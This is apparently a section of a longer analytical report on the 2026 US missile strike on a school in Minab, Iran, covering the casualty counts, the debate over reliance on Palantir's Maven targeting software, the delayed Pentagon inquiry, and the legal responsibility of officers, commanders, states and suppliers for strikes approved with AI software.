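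| Origin of the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March (The New York Times) | At least 175 | Most of them |
| Chair of the UN mission, March (UN News) | More than 168 | "Vast majority" schoolgirls |
| Minab's prosecutor, April (DeCamp) | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, cited in July (Cohen) | 182 | 168 |
| Bloomberg, September (Los Angeles Times) | More than 150 | At least 123 |
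| Drop Site News, October (WBOI) | At least 156 | 120 |

The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, lists 73 boys and 47 girls, 26 women teachers, seven parents, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from the clinic. Drop Site's reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescue workers and published matching numbers, although they may have used the same list. The count is lower than the one Iranian officials gave in March, which makes deliberate inflation less likely. It contradicts early descriptions of the victims as almost all girls. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some of the reported names with body bags and caskets, but no outside body has published a full verified list.

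### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame for the school strike, and that this was unlikely. They described an ordinary human error of the kind that led NATO to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further, arguing that people had built the target list and missed changes in the images that software comparing old and new pictures might have caught. An internet search would have found the school, which Reuters located in Iranian business listings. According to Albergotti's military sources, reviewers normally recheck planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for computer analysis. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested that analysis for this strike.

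By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. This account is largely compatible with the one given in March. The March sources traced the error to a database that people had failed to update. Bloomberg's sources were also considering why nobody caught it, and reliance on software can lead people to stop looking for errors that the software did not create.

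Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government bears the main responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract. Palantir may be right about the contract, but that doesn't settle whether it knew what Centcom's staff expected of Maven. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some of them inside Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running, so the company had some opportunity to learn what the staff expected and correct any misunderstanding.

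After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The company evidently could build such a check within months. The check might not have saved the school, because a program that reads only the official database would have found the same wrong label. To detect the error, such a program would also have needed the analyst's note from 2019, a current image or a public map.

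Without Maven, the label would still have been wrong, and commanders would still have had the alerts about old intelligence. But staff who expected no help from software might have opened a newer image. If CSIS is right that Maven made it possible to attack ten times as many targets, the United States also could not have attacked so many on the first day. The school might have stayed lower on the list until someone checked it. However, IRGC naval sites were a high priority, so the school might have been hit anyway.

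Bloomberg's account of over-reliance is credible, but its connection to the school is weaker than many headlines suggest. The officials said that "some personnel" relied on Maven too much, but the published account does not quote or describe them as saying that this included the people who handled this file. The failure to correct the database is much better supported, because several news organisations reported it from different sources and the satellite images are consistent with it.

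### An unpublished inquiry

Bloomberg's sources say some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which establish what a strike hit. The third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the available imagery and intelligence, had still not begun in early July. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official said instead that a separate investigation by a general from outside Centcom had replaced the third stage. The source who spoke of damage control said both could have gone ahead at once.

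The general submitted findings in April, and Centcom kept them. The official said that the failures went back years and needed more examination. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved, though commanders still bombing Iran might have learned from them. A year earlier, the DIA had contradicted President Trump's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, and its director then lost his job. The sources believe that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat. They are in a position to know this history, but they are inferring the motive.

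In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the November 3 elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. It does not appear to have released the report by early December 2026. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar requirement. The weakness of such a deadline is that the Pentagon also decides when the report is complete.

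### The UN mission and the American response

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September, without waiting for the Pentagon's inquiry, that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It based this on the Minab strike and a second strike the same day in Lamerd, where a weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people.

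"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission's report is not binding. For Minab, the mission's finding on verification is stronger than its finding of indiscriminate attack. The school was a fixed building with years of public evidence about its use, and the United States chose the date of the attack. Just Security had reached much the same conclusion about verification before the reports of bypassed warnings appeared. The word "indiscriminate" better fits a weapon that scatters pellets over a neighbourhood than a missile that hit the building its operators had chosen. The mission's supporters could answer that firing at a list of sites without checking what they are is also a failure to aim at military objectives. Whether anyone committed a crime also depends on what that person knew and intended.

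The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians", but this does not answer the mission, since the strike could still have been a mistake. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the Human Rights Council as useless and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

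Trump first blamed Iran and suggested that it might have Tomahawks, which it does not. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but said that images of missile fragments might be "AI generated" and doubted that any report could be conclusive. In March Hegseth accused Iran of firing missiles from schools, but neither he nor his office offered evidence that anyone had fired missiles from this school.

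### Where a check could have stopped the strike

The easiest opportunity to correct the error came in 2019, when a human analyst looked at the site, saw that it had changed and wrote this down. Linking two databases, or requiring that such notes go to whoever maintains the target's entry, would have been enough. Without either, the officers of 2026 could not have caught the error, however careful they were, unless they looked at the site afresh.

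The alerts were a reason to re-vet the targets, which was probably the last good chance to prevent the strike. Re-vetting would not have needed much labour. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, checking a recent image and a public map, would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The New York Times says that the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the combatant commands. Some targets would have needed far longer than ten minutes, but a painted playground is an obvious clue.

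Another review might still have failed. Earlier reviewers had examined the building and had not changed its label, and someone who opens a file marked as a naval facility tends to see one. A map search is a better check because it returns the word "school" regardless of what the reviewer expects. For the same reason, re-vetting should begin with sources that did not contribute to the original label.

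The civilian-harm team could also have asked what stood next to the base. The officials Bloomberg cited were unsure whether its review would have been enough, which is understandable given the team's size. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day would have had 29 seconds for each, and the old team of ten would have had less than five minutes. But the team would not have needed to study every missile site in the desert and could have concentrated on targets close to homes, clinics and schools.

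The lawyer and the commander had less information to work with. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the mistake, because a naval building is a lawful target. Either of them could still have asked when someone had last looked at the site, which requires no knowledge of Minab or of software. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders already had a worrying answer on their screens. The person who launched the missile from a ship had the least chance of catching the mistake, much like the F-16 pilot who never sees the compound.

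The Decoder reports that American doctrine treats vetting the intelligence behind a target as optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom requested it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it in 2017. If he is right, making vetting compulsory will achieve little until the armed forces train enough people to do it.

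### What inquiries miss

An inquiry begins after something has gone wrong, usually in public view. Investigators work backwards through the decisions that led to the disaster, and each missed chance to prevent it looks obvious because they know the outcome. They rarely examine the hundreds of other files that the same people handled in the same way without harm. Bypassing an alert at Minab looks reckless, but judging how reckless it was would require knowing how many of the other flagged sites had also changed.

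Investigators examined the Vincennes, Kabul and Minab attacks because they went wrong. Comparing the first two, where people worked without targeting software, with Minab, where they used it, therefore cannot prove whether people do better with or without it. Nobody outside the military knows how many schools Maven or its users removed from the target list before February 28, or how many mistaken nominations human analysts would have made on their own.

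Some mistaken strikes are never investigated. A missile that kills 120 children in a town with mobile phones leads to videos, funerals and questions in Congress, but a strike on one family in a remote house may be recorded as a successful attack on a command post. The Kabul strike might have been recorded that way if reporters had not visited the street. The Pentagon has also become less able to find such cases. Its inspector general reported in May that the department had lost or reassigned civilian-harm staff, stopped funding a platform for managing civilian-harm data, and let its senior steering committee lapse, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

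Armed forces could fill part of the gap by auditing strikes at random, including those that nobody has complained about. If reviewers examined 300 of the roughly 13,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 38 days and found no wrong ones, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent, which would still allow for as many as 130 mistaken strikes. If they found ten, the estimated rate would be roughly 3 per cent, and they could compare the targets that came through Maven with the rest. They would also need to count the nominations that staff rejected and record the reasons. Palantir's new function has apparently begun to produce such near misses, and readers would learn more about the accuracy of the target list from a published count of them than from another account of the one entry already known to be wrong.

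## Who is legally responsible when an approved strike is wrong

Suppose an audit finds that the farmhouse was an egg farm. Vans parked outside had misled the software, the officer had approved the strike without opening the footage, and the missile had killed the farmer and three customers. Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike separates three questions that public debate often merges: whether an attack violated IHL, whether it was a war crime, and whether a particular person is guilty of that crime. A state can be responsible for the attack on the farm even if no court could convict anyone involved.

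### The officer who approved the target

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Its Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. The officer intended to hit the building, but a prosecutor would also have to prove that the officer knew it was civilian. (The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, though it claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine has.)

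The four deaths do not prove that knowledge. Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the law almost always defines war crimes of this kind by the attacker's conduct, not by the result. An officer could therefore be guilty of knowingly firing at an egg farm even if the shot missed, but is usually not guilty if he destroyed it by mistake.

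*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) asks whether relying on faulty AI output was a reasonable mistake of fact. Article 32 of the Rome Statute is more lenient. It excludes guilt if a mistake negates the required intent or knowledge, so even an unreasonable mistake can be a defence if it was honest. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, because judges may not believe an officer who claims to have seen a workshop when the footage showed a shop sign and a queue of customers.

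Some courts have also convicted people for recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. Additional Protocol I prohibits "wilfully" attacking civilians, and the judges who convicted Stanislav Galić held that this word covers recklessness but not negligence. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) find that several international courts have taken this view, though inconsistently, and conclude that some so-called mistakes can be war crimes.

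The ICC has set a stricter test for guilt. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga it declined to extend guilt to people who merely foresee a risk and accept it. Soldiers who face trial usually do so in their own country's courts, and *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions how far the rulings of international tribunals bind states. Whether the officer is convicted could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

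The United States took the narrow view after one of its gunships attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

### When relying on the software is reckless

If a court accepts recklessness as enough for a conviction, the verdict depends on what the officer knew about the software. An officer who was told in training that it was reliable was at most careless. Another officer might know that it mistakes farms for workshops when vans are parked outside, see vans in the image, and still approve the strike without opening the footage. That officer was reckless, because they knowingly risked killing whoever was inside.

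An officer who knows only the general error rate is harder to judge. If one nomination in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, an officer who approves 100 targets is almost certain (99.997 per cent) to approve at least one wrongly. A prosecutor could argue that this is close to the knowledge that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires. The defence would reply that the charge concerns one target, and that the officer had a nine in ten chance of being right about it. The defence has the better argument under the Statute. Under a recklessness standard, the outcome should depend heavily on whether the officer skipped an available check.

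Automation bias makes even recklessness hard to prove, because someone who trusts a program may never consciously notice the risk. The legal scholar Marta Bo argued in a 2021 article, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, that lower standards of intent would often not be met when people work with autonomous systems, partly because autonomy changes the conditions in which they make judgements. An army that teaches its operators to trust the software, as the US Army did with Patriot crews, could therefore make them more dangerous and also harder to convict.

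Just Security describes dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, as a more realistic charge after a mistaken strike. A prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The case is fairly simple if the officer was ordered to look at the footage and didn't. But if the orders required only a click, the officer may have fully complied, and the responsibility of the person who wrote the orders matters more.

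### The commander who set the pace

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The prosecutor must prove that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes a stricter test, under which a superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them, but Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies that test only to civilian superiors.

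The civilian test applies to the ICC's 2024 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The warrants allege, among other things, that both men are responsible as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the case could lead the court to examine AI targeting systems. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that no one had yet been prosecuted for war crimes committed with such systems.

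Command responsibility, including its "should have known" standard, requires a crime by a subordinate. If the officer honestly believed the farm was a workshop, then at least under the Rome Statute there was no war crime for the commander to prevent or punish, even if the commander allowed 20 seconds for each file.

Scharf and Bazzy propose treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure it was properly tested, monitor it and intervene when it failed, much as they must train and supervise troops. Developers and procurement officers could also count as commanders, because they shape what the software recommends.

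This describes careful management well, but it is a weak basis for a conviction. Software cannot form an intention, so it cannot commit a crime, and the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Command responsibility requires control over troops, which a programmer lacks. If governments want to punish negligent use of targeting software, they would do better to create a specific offence for it.

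A prosecutor could instead charge the commander over their own orders. A fast pace of strikes alone is weak evidence of intent, since armies often have good reasons to hurry. Choosing to accept a known rate of error is stronger evidence. A commander who orders attacks on all 1,000 people on a list, knowing that about 100 were listed by mistake, can be almost certain that some of the attacks will be aimed at civilians. The proportionality rule does not obviously excuse those deaths, because it concerns harm to civilians near a lawful target, and these civilians are themselves the targets.

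The defence would answer that the commander wanted to hit only the 900 fighters, and that no target list is free of mistakes. If any known error rate amounted to intent, almost every large air campaign would be criminal. Governments have not agreed on an error rate that would make a system unlawful, as Bo notes, so judges would have no number to apply.

A second mistake would be much easier to prosecute than the first. Suppose investigators tell the commander that the software misidentified the egg farm because of the vans, and the commander leaves the settings and the 20-second reviews unchanged. If a missile hits another farm a month later, the commander can no longer claim to have known only that mistakes happen.

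### The state

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes this explicit and provides for compensation where the case demands it. The farmer's relatives would not need to identify a guilty officer or prove that anyone meant to kill civilians.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI creates no unique problem for state responsibility, because a commander still authorises the use of the weapon on the state's behalf. The difficulty, in Pacholska's view, is that IHL is unclear about honest mistakes. On one reading, the attack violated the rule of distinction simply because the building was civilian. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military is enough to comply. Even on that reading, the state may have broken its separate duty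 to verify the target, since nobody opened the footage.

Finding a court that can hear the case may be harder than proving the violation. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and states are generally immune from suits in other countries' courts over their military operations. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two states settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Relatives had also sued the US government and makers of the ship's Aegis system in an American court, but an appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because US law bars suits over wartime combat.

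The state also has a duty to investigate. According to Just Security, a credible allegation of a serious violation triggers that duty, and the Pentagon's own instructions require such inquiries. But a military that investigates itself also decides how much to publish. In 2023 an American strike in Syria aimed at an al-Qaeda leader killed a farmer instead. According to the US Department of Defense, a brigadier general and a team of ten investigated the strike, received training in cognitive bias, and interviewed more than forty witnesses. ABC News' *US airstrike targeting al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer* reports that the inquiry found the strike complied with the law, but that much of the inquiry remains classified. The finding may be correct under the American interpretation of the law, but nobody outside the government can tell, because judging whether the mistake was reasonable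 requires the evidence the approvers had.

Hathaway and Khan argue that states must also correct systems that repeatedly cause errors. They drew on the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found recurring failures, such as misidentifying targets and failing to detect civilians. They doubt that convicting more individuals would fix these failures. In the farmhouse case, imprisoning the officer would not stop the software from mistaking customers' vans for evidence of a workshop.

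### The supplier

The ICC tries individuals, not companies, so the accused would be an executive or an engineer. Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, an accomplice must have helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Someone who sells software for profit will rarely have that purpose. Article 25(3)(d)(ii) covers contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and requires only that the accused knew the group intended to commit it. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* suggests prosecutors would probably rely on this easier test.

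Neither provision fits the egg farm, because nobody in the army intended to attack civilians. An engineer who kept improving target lists for an army known to be deliberately attacking civilians would face much greater legal risk. Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, accuses the United States of using Claude to commit war crimes in Iran and calls Anthropic complicit. These accusations go further than the public evidence, which supports a charge of hasty review better than one of intent to attack civilians.

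A supplier's legal position also depends on what its staff learn after the sale. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from suppliers while armies use them. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that developers keep "privileged access" to their models, though Anthropic denied that it could alter a model after deployment. A company that receives reports of its system misidentifying farms will find it harder to plead ignorance than one whose involvement ended at delivery.

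Close involvement can also expose company staff to attack. They are civilians and lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause military harm or to injure people or damage objects protected from attack, if it would cause that harm directly, and if it is meant to help one side against the other. An engineer in California who improves a general language model does not meet that test. A contractor in a headquarters who adjusts the software to find a launcher for that night's strike probably does. Technicians who only keep the servers running are harder to classify. Anyone who works in a headquarters, whatever their role, may also be killed in a lawful attack on the building.

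The test for military objectives applies to company property. In 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that provided many civilian services. A contract with the Pentagon would not by itself make a data centre a lawful target. The attacker would have to apply the test to each data centre, and then weigh the harm to staff and to civilians who depend on its services.

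### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines create a "responsibility gap", in which civilians die unlawfully and nobody is guilty. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, warns that an autonomous weapon might destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be criminally liable under existing international law. Others usually reply that people choose, test and configure every such system, and that these people can be held responsible under existing law.

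Suppose that in the farmhouse case, a tester had reported that vans misled the software, but the commander never received the report. The commander knew how little time the officers had, and the officer knew only what was on the screen. The three of them together knew enough to prevent the attack, but a criminal court judges what each person knew and intended, so it cannot treat the tester's knowledge as the commander's when deciding guilt. The state has a weaker excuse, because it was responsible for getting the tester's warning to the officer.

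The problem also exists without AI, as the analyst's stranded note about the Minab school showed. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that human soldiers already make honest mistakes without punishment, so a gap created by machines matters only if it is larger. Bo answers that governments should not treat the existing gap as inevitable, and that comparing human and machine errors makes little sense when people and software produce them together. Both have a point. Heller is right that the egg farm case would probably not lead to a war-crimes conviction if a human informant had named the farm. But software can repeat one fault across hundreds of files, which gives governments a stronger reason to punish people who knowingly leave it in place.

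Bo expects courts to pay more attention to foreseeable risks and to failures of supervision. However, Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that legal systems differ on whether failing to act can count as committing a war crime.

Other scholars propose strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake base their proposal on the Yugoslavia tribunal's doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, under which members of a group can be guilty of crimes outside its plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires the crimes to have been foreseeable, and that Cambodia's war-crimes tribunal rejected its broadest form. Strict liability is reasonable for compensation paid by a state, but a prison sentence without fault would probably fall on the officer closest to the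 decision to fire, who is in the moral crumple zone.

Existing criminal law can apply to someone who configures a system knowing that it will send missiles at civilians, but it is much less useful when several people were each a little careless.

### Records as evidence

All these routes depend on reconstructing what the software recommended and what people did with it. The US military has said that it cannot always determine what the software recommended. On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

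When Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked about the strike, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The command then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because finding no indication of AI use means little if nobody kept the relevant records. It also leaves the question in Airwars' headline unanswered. Al-Rawi was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit the car, so even proof that AI was involved would not show that the software had identified the wrong target.

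Airwars reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to select targets. Hathaway and Khan also list incomplete or inaccurate strike logs among the weaknesses of US inquiries. A useful file on the egg farm would need at least the following records, all linked to the same strike number.

| Record | What it could help prove |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings, input data and original output | Whether the fault lay in the data, the program or the chosen cut-off |
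| What the officer saw, which sources the officer opened and for how long | Whether the officer knew of a risk or skipped an available check |
| The officer's reasons, written before the strike | Whether the officer honestly believed the farm was a workshop |
| Length of the queue, time limits and overruled refusals | Whether the commander made a proper review impossible |
| Test results and earlier error reports, with the names of those who received them | What the commander, the armed forces and the supplier knew |

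An army has to save the system's original output because it may be impossible to reproduce later. Scharf and Bazzy warn that experts may be unable to reconstruct how a system worked if it has changed since the strike. Rerunning a language model can also produce a different answer from the one the officer read. The officer's written reasons are useful only if they name evidence an investigator can check.

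The US government already does some of the necessary labelling. According to Airwars, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite intelligence, said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated products. If the armed forces kept that disclosure in each strike's file, they could at least tell a bereaved family whether such a product had been used.
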